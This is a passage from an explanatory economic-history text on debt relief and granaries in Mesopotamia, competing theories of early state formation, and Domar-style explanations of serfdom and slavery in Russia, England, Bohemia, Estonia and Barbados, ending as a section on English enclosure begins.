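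Kings sometimes cancelled debts. Enmetena, who ruled Lagash around 2400 BCE, claimed to have cancelled barley debts and returned children to their mothers, and Urukagina claimed to have freed citizens imprisoned for debt. The best-preserved edict dates from 1646 BCE, when King Ammi-saduqa of Babylon cancelled many arrears owed to the palace, along with private loans of barley and silver at interest, though not loans that financed trade. He also freed citizens whom debt had forced into bondage, but not people born as slaves.

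A common explanation for the debt cancellations is that kings were protecting their own claims on the population. A man who worked off a debt in someone else's fields was of little use as a taxpayer or soldier. Kings praised themselves in their inscriptions, so Enmetena and Urukagina may have done less than they claimed. The Babylonian edicts seem to have had real effects, because some contracts include a statement that they were made after the king's decree, and this statement would have protected the lender. But an edict cancelled only existing debts. Families still needed to borrow after a bad harvest, and later kings had to issue new edicts.

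### Insurance or a source of power

The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe compared the Mesopotamian temple to a great bank, run by priests who lived off peasants living at bare subsistence. Other scholars, including Nicholas Postgate and Gil Stein, have stressed that a big institution could survive losses that would ruin a single household, and Postgate thought this made society as a whole more stable. Paulette doubts that a stable institution always meant security for its dependants. A temple can survive a famine well while the people who work for it go hungry. He also points out that large, centrally planned systems have often been less flexible than local ones.

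The size of a grain store doesn't show what it was for. Paulette estimated how many people the excavated granaries of the third millennium BC could have fed, and found too much variety to fit the common image of a central store that supplied everyone. On the Khabur river in Syria, small villages had surprisingly large stores. Some archaeologists think the grain was for export to a distant city, others that it was for herders in the surrounding steppe, and others that the villagers kept it for themselves. The silos may have served to extract grain if it was exported, and were insurance if the villagers kept it, but the ruins could look the same either way.

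In *Feeding the people*, Johnson (2017) analysed more than 1,000 tablets about the granary at Umma under the Third Dynasty and found that it was an administrative office in charge of many stores rather than one big warehouse. It mainly supplied the state's livestock and the cult of the province's chief god, and officials did not use it to feed the general population directly. This is evidence against a public famine reserve, at least in Umma. The interest-free loans suggest that the system was not purely predatory either, although most of the known borrowers already worked for the state or its temples.

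So the stores did insure people, but mainly those inside the system. Such insurance can also be a source of power, since a labourer who left would lose his ration, his plot and his access to loans. How strongly this held people in place depended on what they could find elsewhere, and the private economy that might have employed them is the part the tablets cover worst.

If relief was the main purpose of the loans, lending should have risen after poor harvests. The Girsu loans are most common in the last years of King Shulgi and the first year of his successor, Amar-Suena. They then drop sharply, with no comparable drop in other tablets from the province. Notizia cannot tell whether the drop reflects a change in the economy, political events or which tablets survived.

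## Whether the first states seized grain or organised irrigation

The Girsu tablets come from a state that already had rulers, scribes and taxes. Uruk, another Sumerian city, had public buildings some 1,500 years earlier, so the tablets can't show how anyone first came to rule over a group of towns and villages. Economists have tested two rival explanations. One is that elites arose because grain was easy to seize. The other is that farmers accepted a government because they needed one to bring water to their fields.

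### Why grain is easier to take than cassava

A field of barley ripens all at once. The family has to cut it quickly and store it for the rest of the year, so a tax collector who arrives after the harvest finds many months of food in one place. Grain also keeps well and holds a lot of energy for its weight, which makes it worth carting to a distant palace. By contrast, farmers can leave cassava, a starchy tropical root, in the ground and dig it up at any time of year, but it rots soon after that. Roots and tubers are also about 70% water, which makes them heavy to transport for the energy they provide.

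In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott observed that nearly all the early states lived on grain, and that "History records no cassava states". He did not dispute the usual view that farming had to produce a surplus before anyone could live off it, but Mayshar, Moav and Pascali challenge it in *The Origin of the State* (2021). They argue that elites arose where people depended on crops that others could take, and that the land's productivity mattered little.

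One of their examples is New Guinea, where people took up farming at about the same time as the Egyptians but grew bananas, taro and yam. After the sweet potato arrived from America in the seventeenth century, harvests and population grew and people slaughtered more pigs at their festivals, but still no ruler united the small warring groups of the highlands.

Some farmers seem to have chosen crops to protect their food from soldiers and thieves. During the Dutch wars of the late sixteenth century, villagers along the Spanish army's route found they could survive its requisitioning by leaving their potatoes in the ground, because soldiers preferred to empty barns. In Malawi today, many women, especially single women, grow bitter and toxic kinds of cassava. These take much more work to make edible, and thieves leave them alone.

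Some states do not fit the grain explanation neatly. The Incas freeze-dried potatoes in the mountains of Peru, which made a root crop fairly storable, though they also grew maize. Venice and several African kingdoms lived mainly on taxing trade. Mayshar and colleagues admit that a division into cereals and everything else is too crude.

### How a tax can create its own surplus

Mayshar and colleagues dispute the view, held by Adam Smith, Engels and Childe, that a tax collector needs a surplus to collect. They argue that before industry, extra food mostly led to extra people. Hunter-gatherers became more productive over the millennia and their numbers grew, but they did not develop a class of rulers. If farming populations grew in the same way, they would have eaten any surplus long before an elite could form.

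A made-up example shows how an elite could still live off the farmers. Suppose L farmers together produce 10√L units of food a year. Each additional farmer adds less than the one before, because the good land is already in use. Each farmer needs 1 unit a year to live, and the population grows when output per head is above that and shrinks when it is below. Without a tax, the population settles where 10√L = L, which gives L = 100. The 100 farmers eat all 100 units they produce, so there is no surplus.

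Now an elite arrives and takes 20% of every harvest. In the first year the farmers have 80 units left for 100 people. Some starve, leave or have fewer children. The population stops falling when what remains after the tax is again enough for everyone:

0.8 × 10√L = L

This gives L = 64. The 64 farmers produce 80 units. The elite takes 16, and the remaining 64 units are just enough for the farmers to live on. Each farmer now produces 1.25 units instead of 1 because fewer people share the good land, but the tax takes the extra 0.25, so the surplus exists only because of the tax.

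With a tax rate of t, the population settles at 100(1−t)² and the elite receives 100t(1−t). The elite's income is highest at a rate of 50%, when 25 farmers produce 50 units and the elite takes half. Above that rate, it loses more from the shrinking population than it gains from the higher tax.

The result depends on the assumption that population always adjusts until people live at subsistence. If families limit births or population adjusts slowly, a surplus can exist before any tax. Mayshar and colleagues say they cannot test whether surplus led to hierarchy or the reverse, so the argument shows that hierarchy didn't require a prior surplus but doesn't rule out that one existed.

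Their formal model is less bleak than this example because it includes bandits, who leave farmers worse off than a selfish elite does. Stored grain attracts both bandits and tax collectors, and farmers can avoid both by growing tubers. An elite that wants a steady income therefore has reason to keep bandits out and to keep its tax low enough that farmers go on growing grain. A state can survive only if the tax pays for defence and cereals outyield tubers by enough that farmers accept the tax.

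### Four tests of the cereal theory

Mayshar and colleagues tested the theory on four sets of data, which run from before the start of farming to the twentieth century.

| Data | What the test compares | Estimated effect of cereals |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethnographic Atlas*, a catalogue of pre-industrial societies | 952 societies, most of them observed between 1800 and 1950 | 1.17 levels more on a five-level scale of political hierarchy |
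| Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops between the Americas and the Old World | The territories of 151 modern countries, from 1000 to 1950 | 0.19 more on a hierarchy scale from 0 to 1, for a typical (one standard deviation) rise in the advantage of cereals over roots |
| Ancient cities | About 17,000 squares on a world map | A city by 400 CE is 19.7 percentage points likelier (average 4.9%) |
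| Sites dated to before or after the start of farming | The same squares in both periods | The chance of finding a site rises by 14.2 percentage points more |

In the first test, one level is the step from a tribe to a small chiefdom, or from a large chiefdom to a state. A plain comparison of societies would be misleading, because rulers can influence what people grow. In the seventeenth century, a leader of the Bushong in the Congo promoted maize while turning his people into a kingdom. The Lele, who lived across the river in the same environment, adopted neither cereals nor kings. Mayshar and colleagues therefore used data on climate, which rulers can't change, to calculate how many more calories cereals could yield than roots in each place, and counted only the differences in crops that this advantage predicted. Climate could also affect politics in other ways, such as through disease.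 With a long list of such factors held constant, the effect of growing cereals was 0.80 levels. The productivity of the land had no clear effect.

The Columbian Exchange lets researchers compare the same places before and after new crops became available. Before 1500, the Americas had cassava, potatoes and sweet potatoes but only one major cereal, maize. The Old World had all the other major cereals but only yam among the four main root crops. After 1500, hierarchy increased most where cereals' advantage over roots had grown most, and it had not been changing differently in those places beforehand. The timing is a problem, though, because most of the effect appears in the sixteenth century, while Mayshar and colleagues date the adoption of American crops in Europe and Africa mainly to the seventeenth. European conquest was also changing governments at the time. Leaving out colonies reduces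 the effect by about a third.

The test for ancient cities uses the places where wild ancestors of crops grew. Of the squares with wild cereals but no wild roots, 21% had a city, against 1.3% of all other squares. Cities were no more common where both grew than where neither did. We would expect this if farmers with a choice preferred the crop that was harder to take. These places may also have differed in some other way, and the effect falls by half when squares are compared only with others in the same modern country.

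The last test deals with that problem by comparing each square before and after farming began. But archaeological sites are much weaker evidence of a state than cities are, because villages without rulers also leave such sites.

None of the tests can show why cereals mattered. Grain is also easier to trade, and trade may require someone to keep order on the roads. Large stores are easier to build and guard than many small ones, which may have given early communities a reason to appoint leaders. Mayshar and colleagues accept that these explanations also fit their results.

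### What a replication found

In a replication also titled *The Origin of the State*, Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) re-examined the test based on the *Ethnographic Atlas*. Using the original data and code, they got almost exactly the published figures. They then checked whether three claims still held when they made other reasonable choices.

The evidence that cereals lead to more hierarchy held up in some versions of the analysis and weakened in others. When Cook and colleagues capped the most extreme 3% of values for the cereal advantage, the effect fell to about half its published size, and chance could easily explain what was left. The effect also lost statistical significance when they controlled for both climate zones and land productivity.

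The claim that productive land has no effect of its own held up in most versions of the analysis. But in two versions, where an automatic procedure chose which other factors to hold constant, productive land was associated with more hierarchy and cereals were not.

Among farming societies, those that relied more on agriculture had more complex hierarchies, whichever crop they grew. This contradicts the claim that societies living on roots have no more hierarchy than societies without farming. The original analysis had put root growers and non-farmers in the same comparison group.

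A weaker result in a smaller or noisier sample does not prove that cereals had no effect, and the replication did not cover the other three tests. But the *Atlas* is the only one of the four sources that records what people grew. The others use climate, wild plants or distance as proxies. It is still plausible that cereals favoured states, but the evidence no longer supports the stronger claim that farming without cereals made no difference.

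### When the river moved

Cereals came thousands of years too early to explain either inequality or the timing of the first states. In *The Economic Origins of Government*, Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023) look to a flood for an explanation of the timing. Around 2850 BCE, the river that watered southern Iraq broke through its banks and moved to a new bed, typically 30 to 40 kilometres away. Such a shift can take only days or weeks.

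People whose fields no longer got water from the river had to move away, live from herding or bring the water back by canal. Until then, extended families had settled their own disputes and dug their own short channels from the river. A long canal had to cross the land of several families, and none would want to dig its stretch unless it trusted the others to dig theirs and not to take too much water afterwards. Allen and colleagues theorise that the families solved this by accepting a common government and paying it tribute.

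The river shift can be used to test this theory against one based on extraction. If elites form states to take food from farmers, new states should appear along the rivers, where fields still produce a harvest, but if farmers form states to organise canals, new states should appear where the river has moved away.

Allen and colleagues divided the plain into five-kilometre squares and followed them from 3900 to 2700 BCE. They compared the change in squares that lost their river with that in squares whose access to water stayed the same. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two groups, which had been developing in similar ways before the flood.

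Squares that lost the river became 14 percentage points more likely to belong to a state, compared with an average of 6% over the whole period. The increase came from new states such as Nippur, Adab and Umma rather than from the expansion of old ones like Uruk. The squares also became 12 points more likely to have a canal, and the nearest city became 11 points more likely to have a defensive wall. The chance of recorded tribute in that city rose by 21 points, compared with an average of 19%.

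The effect was largest where cooperation was most useful. It was 18 points in densely settled areas and only 3 in sparse ones. The plain slopes from the north-west to the south-east, so a single canal could serve villages that lay roughly north and south of each other, while villages side by side each needed their own. The effect was 22 points where villages could share a canal and about zero where they couldn't.

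### Consent or control of the canal

Allen and colleagues take these results as evidence against coercion, because states formed where there was suddenly less to seize. They also searched the surviving tablets for leaders' titles. The word *lugal*, which means "big man" and came to mean the head of a state, appears only after the flood. A word for lesser chiefs became about 40% more common. In their view, the new rulers had no direct power over individuals and had to work through the heads of families, who helped make decisions and carried them out.

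The evidence on tribute is much weaker than the figure suggests. A city counts as having recorded tribute if excavators found a cuneiform tablet there, since most tablets of this period list goods that a government collected or handed out. The word for tribute is rare in the texts, and a list of deliveries doesn't show whether people gave the goods willingly or under threat.

The canals don't settle the matter either. Anyone who wanted to go on farming land without a river would have needed one, whoever was in charge. A canal made the land productive again, but it also let whoever controlled it cut off the water to a village that refused to pay. Mayshar, Moav and Zvika Neeman similarly argued in 2017 that irrigation works made it easier for a state to control farmers and take their produce, and that states did not arise to build them. On this reading, villages that shared a canal formed states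 more often because one ruler could put pressure on all of them at once. Allen and colleagues have good evidence of where the new states appeared, but it doesn't rule out this explanation of why people obeyed them.

The main result also rests on only one flood and about five new states, whose borders are partly guesswork. Allen and colleagues repeated the calculation using only excavated palaces and temples instead of borders and got a similar effect of 16 points. They also adjusted for the similarity between neighbouring squares, but these checks can't make up for having only one flood to study.

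Five cities, including Uruk, had administrative buildings before the river moved, so the flood can't explain how their governments began. It may still explain why governments spread over the countryside.

A government that farmers set up to coordinate canals can later turn to extraction. Allen and colleagues accept this, since a state needs some power of enforcement to do its job. They note that, according to historians, popular assemblies lost their role in decisions and slavery became more important from about 2000 BCE. To test whether rulers still provided anything in return, they extended the study to 1950 CE, which added five river shifts. Land that lost its river was still about 10 percentage points more likely to get a canal under the later states and empires. They take this as a sign of some reciprocity between rulers and subjects, but a ruler who cared only about revenue would also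 have restored water to the land he taxed.

### Rulers who could not see the harvest

Being able to carry grain away is of limited use to a ruler who doesn't know how much there is. In *Origins of Early Democracy* (2020), the political scientists Ali Ahmed and David Stasavage argue that this ignorance gave producers a share in government.

Suppose a district needs 50 units of grain to live on and harvests 100 in a good year and 60 in a bad one. A ruler who can see the fields takes 50 in good years and 10 in bad ones. If he can't see them, the farmers will tell him every year that the harvest was bad. He can settle for 10 each time, or demand 50 and ruin the district whenever they are telling the truth. It may suit him better to give the farmers a seat on a council, where they agree to pay 30 in good years. He then collects more than 10 on average, and they gain a say in how he rules and some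 protection against a demand for 50.

Ahmed and Stasavage tested this with a worldwide sample of pre-industrial societies. Councils were more common where the quality of farmland varied a lot over short distances, which would have made harvests hard to judge from the capital. A ruler could instead employ officials to measure the land and the crop, and bureaucracies seem to have replaced councils in some societies. These are correlations, and places with patchy land may have differed in other ways that favoured councils.

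The argument could help to explain why the assemblies declined in Mesopotamia. The better officials became at measuring and recording grain, the less a king needed the heads of families to tell him what their people could pay. But the dates are too rough to show that this caused the decline.

### How far the theories conflict

The cereal theory and the canal theory mostly explain different things. Mayshar and colleagues compare regions of the world to explain where states could exist at all. Allen and colleagues study one plain where barley was the main crop throughout, so differences between crops can't explain why a state formed around Nippur rather than elsewhere on the plain. But a need for canals alone would hardly have supported palaces and scribes if farmers had had only cassava to hand over as tax.

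The two accounts also agree more than the words "seizure" and "cooperation" suggest. In both, farmers hand over grain in return for either water or protection from bandits. Mayshar and colleagues state that their theory holds whether or not the elite meant well.

The main disagreement is whether the first rulers needed the farmers' consent. Allen and colleagues think they did, because a ruler without his own army had to persuade the heads of families, and the families could still leave for the new riverbank or take up herding. If they are right, consent mattered most before the canal was finished, because afterwards a family that left would lose irrigated fields it had helped to create.

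## Serfdom and slavery where labour was scarce

A ruler whose subjects can leave for equally good land has to let them keep most of what they grow, unless he stops them from leaving. Governments and landowners did stop them in Russia, Estonia and the Caribbean, where there were too few people to work the land. But labour became scarce in England too, after the plague of 1348, and there serfdom disappeared. (A serf was a peasant whom the law tied to a lord's estate and who owed the lord work or payments. A slave was an owner's property.)

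### Free land, free peasants and landlords who do not work

The best-known explanation of why landlords turned to force comes from the economist Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), which a journal published in 1970 as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*.

Where good land is free to everyone, a landlord can collect hardly any rent. Suppose the government gives all the land to a class of landlords, and peasants have to work for one of them but can choose which. If each peasant family harvests 1,500 kilograms of grain a year, a landlord who leaves his tenants 1,200 will lose them to a neighbour who offers 1,300, and the bidding continues until the landlords again keep almost nothing. If the government also forbids peasants to move, the bidding stops, and each landlord can take everything above subsistence.

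Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and non-working landowners can exist together, but never all three. Free land and free peasants produced the family farms of the American North. Free peasants can coexist with non-working landowners once land is scarce enough to earn rent. Where free land and non-working landowners coexist, the peasants are serfs or slaves.

Domar argued that free land leads to serfdom only if the government is willing to bind the peasants. Otherwise, it leads to free farmers. Serfdom can also arise without free land. The Russian state imposed it in Ukraine in the eighteenth century, when free land may already have run out. Domar took the government's behaviour as given and admitted that this seriously weakened his theory. Conning later turned the theory into a formal model in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*,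 where the outcome also depends on farming technology and on who owned the land at the start.

Domar also worked out when an owner would give up forced labour. Let P_f and P_s be the output of a free worker and a slave, W_f the free worker's wage and W_s the cost of keeping a slave. The owner gains from switching to free workers only if

P_f − P_s > W_f − W_s

Suppose a free worker produces 150 and earns 110, while a slave produces 120 and costs 60 to keep. The free worker produces 30 more but costs 50 more, so the owner keeps the slave. If population growth then pushes the free wage down to 65 and the difference in output stays the same, the free worker costs only 5 more and the owner makes more from free workers. Domar wrote that in such a crowded society slaves "become free provided they stay poor".

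### How Russian peasants lost the right to leave

Domar got the idea from a historian's account of Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. Moscow spent 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595 at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden, and it fought the Crimean Tatars almost continuously. Taxes could not support an army that reportedly exceeded 300,000 men under Ivan the Terrible. The government therefore paid its servicemen in land and expected them to live off the peasants who farmed it. But from 1552 the conquest of the Volga opened up better soil, and peasants left the centre of the country in large numbers.

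Landowners disagreed about whether peasants should be free to move. Great magnates favoured free movement because they could attract peasants with privileges and protection, while the lesser servicemen, who kept losing peasants to them, wanted a ban. Ivan's persecutions and the civil war that followed weakened the magnates, and the servicemen got the ban. Even peasant communities had a reason to object when members left, because they owed taxes collectively and those who stayed had to pay for those who had gone.

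The scarcity of labour shows in Russian novels of the early nineteenth century, where a landowner's rank depends on how many "souls" (male serfs) he owns and the size of his land is seldom mentioned.

The timing fits the theory well, but Domar described his research as skin-deep. He could not establish whether peasants in Poland-Lithuania moved to the empty lands of Ukraine before serfdom tightened or in response.

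### England after the Black Death

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349. It returned several times, and the population stayed low until the sixteenth century. English lords had far more land than people to work it, as the Russian servicemen would later.

They also turned to the government. An ordinance of 1349 and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 fixed wages at pre-plague levels, required people without enough land of their own to accept work at that rate, and punished those who left before their contract ended. Courts fined thousands of people under these laws.

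The laws may have slowed the rise in wages but did not stop it. Food prices stayed high at first, so a day's pay bought little more in the 1350s than before the plague. Once prices fell in the 1370s, real wages climbed, and by the mid-fifteenth century a labourer's daily wage bought roughly twice as much as in the early fourteenth. These figures rest mostly on the daily pay of builders and farm workers. Nobody knows how many days they worked in a year, so their yearly incomes may have grown less.

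Serfdom declined over the same period. A lord who insisted on the old labour services risked losing his tenants to another lord who asked for less. In 1381 the government crushed rebels who demanded an end to serfdom, but lords kept replacing labour services with money rents. By 1500 few serfs were left, although no law had abolished serfdom.

Domar admitted that his theory was of little help here. He thought English landowners had been too divided to restore serfdom. The plague cannot have hit every estate equally, and lords who had lost the most peasants would have gained from letting other lords' peasants move. He also considered whether lords had switched to sheep, which need a lot of land and few workers, but he dropped the idea because legal exports of English wool fell by 27% between 1350 and 1400.

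### Brenner's argument and the replies to it

East of the river Elbe, in what is now eastern Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic and the Baltic states, serfdom became stricter instead. After the German conquest of Estonia in the thirteenth century, each peasant household owed about two days of work a week. In the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, Estonian peasants lost the right to own land and to move, and their duties grew. In Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, the crown and parliament passed laws between 1450 and 1500 that let landlords restrict migration and demand more labour.

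In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner argued that population could not explain serfdom, because the same loss of people had opposite results in eastern and western Europe. He thought the outcome depended on which class was stronger. Western peasants had built strong village communities through long struggles with their lords, whereas lords had directed the settlement of much of the east, so villages there were less able to resist.

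Michael Postan and John Hatcher, who had written about the role of population in medieval England, replied that they had never treated it as the only cause. Heide Wunder, a historian of rural Germany, objected that eastern villages had strong communal institutions too. Brenner's argument also risks being circular, because if the only evidence that lords were stronger is that they won, their strength cannot explain why they won.

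Evidence from Bohemia supports Wunder's objection. According to *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021), each village there had a headman, a council of elders and its own charter. But landlords used these institutions too. They gave headmen favours and made the whole village responsible for delivering labour, so villagers reported neighbours who ran away. The charters also protected some people. In 1757, 16% of villages owed no forced labour, thanks to privileges that most of them had held for centuries.

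The Bohemian landlords also had to cooperate with each other. Any one of them could gain by sheltering a runaway from another estate, but if they all did so, serfdom would collapse. The rulers of Bohemia solved this by obliging landlords to return each other's serfs. When serfs rebelled, as they did repeatedly between 1680 and 1775, the state sent troops. This fits Domar's point about the divided English landowners. Brenner may be right that power decided the outcome, but part of that power was the lords' ability to stop competing for workers.

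*Was Serfdom Good for the Economy?* found evidence in the archives of a large Bohemian estate against theories that serfdom benefited both lords and serfs. Those theories hold that lords supplied things, such as mills and credit, that markets had failed to provide.

### Why scarcity can work both ways

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) built a model in which scarce labour can lead to either more or less coercion. An employer first spends money on "guns", which stand for anything that makes refusal worse for the worker, such as guards, friendly courts or confiscated identity papers. If g is the harm the employer can do to a worker who refuses, and ū is the worker's outside option, a worker who refuses ends up with ū − g.

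A worker who accepts chooses an effort a, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that the work succeeds. A success yields x units of output, which sell at price P. The employer pays a wage only after a success. If he raises g by one unit, he can cut that wage by one unit, and since he pays it with probability a, he saves a on average. If guns cost him ηχ(g) in total, he keeps buying them until one more unit costs as much as it saves:

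ηχ′(g) = a

Here η measures how costly coercion is, which depends largely on the law, and χ′(g) is the rate at which that cost rises with coercion. In the equation, effort and coercion rise together. An employer who wants hard work would have to pay wages often, so he gains more from threats that keep those wages low. The most productive employers therefore coerce the most. How much effort an employer wants depends on Px − ū, the value of a success minus the worker's outside option.

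Scarce labour raises both parts of that difference. Fewer workers bring less grain to market, so its price rises and forced labour becomes more valuable. But workers also become more valuable to towns and other employers, which improves their outside option. Suppose Px is 100 and ū is 40 before a plague, a difference of 60. If the plague raises Px to 110 and ū to 70, the difference shrinks to 40 and coercion falls. If it raises Px to 130 and ū only to 45, the difference grows to 85 and coercion rises.

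Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe resembled the first case and eastern Europe the second. Western cities gave runaway serfs somewhere to go. In the east, cities were few and weak, and western demand kept up the price of the lords' grain. This is plausible, but they did not measure either effect. They describe another way scarcity can reduce coercion. If landlords have to pay for guards before they know how many workers they will get, guards are a poor investment where people are few.

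A model that allows for both outcomes can't be tested by showing that both occurred. Testing it would require measuring prices and outside options in many countries, and Klein and colleagues say the data for this do not survive.

### Villages in Bohemia

Klein and colleagues instead compared villages within one country, under the same laws. They used a 1757 tax register with usable data on 11,336 Bohemian villages. The average village had 13 households and owed its landlord 27 days of human labour a week. Many serfs also had to bring oxen or horses. If the animals' work is converted into the human labour it would replace, the average village owed the equivalent of 321 days.

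Klein and colleagues tested whether villages with more land per household owed more labour. A simple comparison could be misleading if something else, such as the kind of work the landlord needed, affected both. For 5,199 villages, they therefore used land per household in 1654 to predict land per household in 1757, and used only the predicted differences in the comparison. This works if the other influences on labour duties arose after 1654.

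Villages with more land per household owed more forced labour. Where land per household was lowest, 10% more of it went with almost 4% more human labour, but the effect shrank to nothing in the 5% of villages with the most land. The effect was much larger when animal labour was included, with 10% more land per household going with at least 5% more labour in nearly 95% of villages. Klein and colleagues suggest that landlords could check more easily whether an ox had turned up than whether a person had.

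But families with larger farms may simply have owed more work, just as tenants with larger farms pay more rent. A Bohemian household's duties depended on the size of its holding, and only full peasant holdings owed animal labour. The results are consistent with Domar's hypothesis, but they don't clearly separate the effect of scarce labour from an ordinary charge for land.

They also give little support to the idea that towns weakened serfdom. In an earlier version of the research, *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie (2017) saw support for the view that weak towns helped serfdom survive in Bohemia. The later analysis found hardly any link between nearby towns and forced labour. The only clear link was that villages near larger towns outside their own estate owed more labour, perhaps because landlords sold their produce there. But only 3% to 4% of Bohemians lived in towns of more than 5,000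 people, compared with 17% to 19% in western Europe, so Bohemia can't show what stronger towns would have done.

### Plagues in Estonia

*Contagious coercion* (Raster, 2023) avoids the problem of farm size by measuring labour duties in Estonia per unit of land. Raster collected thousands of written agreements that fixed what each serf household owed its lord. The unit was the *haken*, about six hectares of suitable soil. In 1732 the average duty was about 27 days of work a week per haken. A typical household had a quarter to half a haken, so its members and any farmhands owed roughly 7 to 14 days a week between them.

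Plague struck Estonia in 1605–6, 1657 and 1710–12. The last outbreak reduced the population by an estimated 57%, but some manors lost all their serfs and others lost none. Within a county, none of the many factors Raster checked, such as soil, roads and earlier labour duties, predicted which manors would suffer most, so the deaths come close to a random experiment.

The table shows how many more days per haken a manor demanded if it had lost half its people, compared with a manor in the same parish whose population had not changed.

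| Plague | Year of the labour records | Average days per haken a week | Extra days after losing half the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1605–6 | 1638 | 7.1 | 0.07 |
| 1657 | 1688 | 24.1 | 0.4 |
| 1710–12 | 1732 | 27.5 | 4.3 |
| 1710–12, using recorded deaths | 1732 | 26.9 | 9.4 |

The first two rows are weak evidence. Raster had no death records for those plagues, so he used changes in population instead, and the average manor had grown by the later count. The last row uses recorded deaths to isolate the population loss that plague caused. Its estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about half a day to 18 days.

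Even so, the result for 1710–12 is the best evidence for Domar's hypothesis among these studies. So many farmers had died that land was less scarce, and in a free market its rent should have fallen, but the survivors had to provide more labour for each hectare. Raster also reports that the effect was stronger where serfs had fewer outside options, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts. Estonia's landlords were a small German-speaking elite who controlled access to the towns and helped each other recover runaway serfs.

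Denmark offers a more direct test of how a ban on movement affects pay. In 1733 it reintroduced a form of serfdom aimed at farmhands. Jensen, Radu and colleagues, in *The Introduction of Serfdom and Labor Markets*, compared the wages of farmhands with those of other workers on the same kinds of estates and found evidence that the restrictions hurt farmhands more.

Landowners short of workers could also invest. Marczinek (2026), in *Labour Scarcity and Productivity*, found that regions of northern Europe hit by a plague in the 1710s moved into exports that required more capital. Their populations recovered within four decades, but the gains in productivity lasted almost a century. This is compatible with Raster's finding, since a landlord can buy better equipment and still demand more work from his serfs.

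### Barbados and labour as property

Landowners in the Caribbean went further than tying workers to an estate. English colonists found Barbados uninhabited and settled it in 1627. At first they grew tobacco and cotton, often on small farms, helped by servants from Britain who worked for several years in return for their passage.

In the 1640s planters began to grow sugar. Cane spoils soon after cutting, so a planter needed a mill and a boiling house nearby, and enough cane to keep them running. Few smallholders could afford this. Land prices soared, wealthy planters and merchants bought up farms, and many sellers left for other colonies. Sugar at least sped up the move towards large estates, which some historians think had already begun.

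By the 1650s servants were harder to recruit. They could choose another colony or stay at home, and they were free to leave when their contract ended. Traders brought enslaved Africans, who had no such choice. Domar's theory needs some adjustment for Barbados, which is small and by then had hardly any free land. Free workers were expensive there because they had options in Britain and on the American mainland.

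By 1680 about 38,000 enslaved people lived on the island, roughly two for every white colonist. About 175 planters, who each owned at least 60 people, held more than half of both the land and the enslaved population.

A planter could sell enslaved people, mortgage them or leave them to his heirs, and he also owned the children of the women he enslaved. A 1668 law classed enslaved people as real estate, like land, which helped keep a plantation and its workforce together when the owner died. Families could therefore pass on labour as wealth, as they had in the Roman slave economies.

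Domar explained how a market puts a price on a person. A buyer will pay up to the value of everything the enslaved worker is expected to produce, minus upkeep, with later years discounted at the rate of interest r:

price = Σ (output − upkeep) / (1 + r)^t

The sum runs over each year t of the worker's expected life. If a worker produces £5 a year more than their upkeep for eight years and the interest rate is 10%, the price is about £27. At that price the buyer earns only the normal rate of interest, and may well complain that slavery is barely profitable, because the surplus has gone to the previous owner. Low returns on the purchase price therefore don't show that slavery was about to die out.

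The trade in enslaved people also made their lives worse. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a market moves people to the owners who can get the most out of their work, and those owners coerce them hardest.

Planters could not have kept this property without violence and laws that permitted it. Under the Barbados slave code of 1661, enslaved people who struck a white colonist could be whipped, branded or mutilated, and an owner who killed someone while punishing them normally faced no penalty. Enslaved people needed a written pass to leave the plantation, and colonists had to help catch runaways. Jamaica and South Carolina copied much of the code. For many decades more enslaved people died in Barbados than were born there, and planters replaced them with new captives from Africa.

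Scarce labour alone doesn't explain why slavery became widespread in some colonies and not in others. Domar found that the American South, with its empty fertile land and valuable crops, fitted his theory almost too easily. But the North also had empty land and used far fewer slaves. He wondered whether this was because southern farms had work for most of the year, but left the question open.

### What resistance and abolition changed

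Enslaved people in Barbados ran away, worked slowly and planned revolts. The authorities executed dozens of them after discovering plots in 1675 and 1692. Once planters had cleared the forest, the island had few places to hide. But in mountainous Jamaica, communities of escaped slaves fought the British until they won treaties in 1739 that recognised their freedom. The largest revolt began in 1791 in the French colony of Saint-Domingue. It ended slavery there and led to the colony's independence as Haiti in 1804.

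Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and ended slavery in most of its colonies in 1834, but most of the freed people had to work unpaid for their former owners for part of the week until 1838. Parliament paid the owners £20 million in compensation and paid the enslaved nothing. Planters could no longer buy or inherit workers, but they kept their land. In Barbados they owned nearly all the land and rented out houses and garden plots on condition that the tenants worked for the estate, often for low wages. In Jamaica and British Guiana, where there was unused land, many freed people started their own farms. Planters there complained of a labour shortage and brought in workers from India under contracts that bound them for years.

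Serfs in eastern Europe also gained their freedom without gaining land. Bohemia's ruler abolished serfdom in 1781, but peasants owed forced labour until 1848. In Estonia, the landlords' assemblies abolished serfdom in 1816 and 1819. The landlords kept the land and could now evict the people who farmed it, and labour duties remained legal until the middle of the century. Historians generally find that living standards fell in the decades after abolition.

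The right to move still made a difference. Former serfs in Estonia had to register with the police when they changed manors, and Raster used these records to follow them. On average, they moved to manors that demanded 2.28 fewer days of work a week per haken than the ones they had left. Landlords now had to compete for tenants, at least to some degree.

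## The enclosure of common land in England

Landlords in Estonia and planters in Barbados kept their land after their serfs and slaves were freed, so many of the freed people went on working for them. In England, where serfdom had almost disappeared by 1500, some villagers had common rights, which let them graze animals or gather fuel on land they did not own. Enclosure abolished these rights and divided the land into private farms, usually with hedges, fences or walls around the fields. Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts, most of them between 1750 and 1830.

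### An open-field village

A typical village of this kind had three large fields with no fences between the holdings. *The Enclosure of Open Fields* (McCloskey 1972) describes each field as hundreds of strips of less than an acre. A farmer's strips were scattered across all three fields, and he had to follow a crop rotation that the village set. He kept what he grew, but other people's animals could graze on his strips after the harvest and in any year when the field lay fallow.

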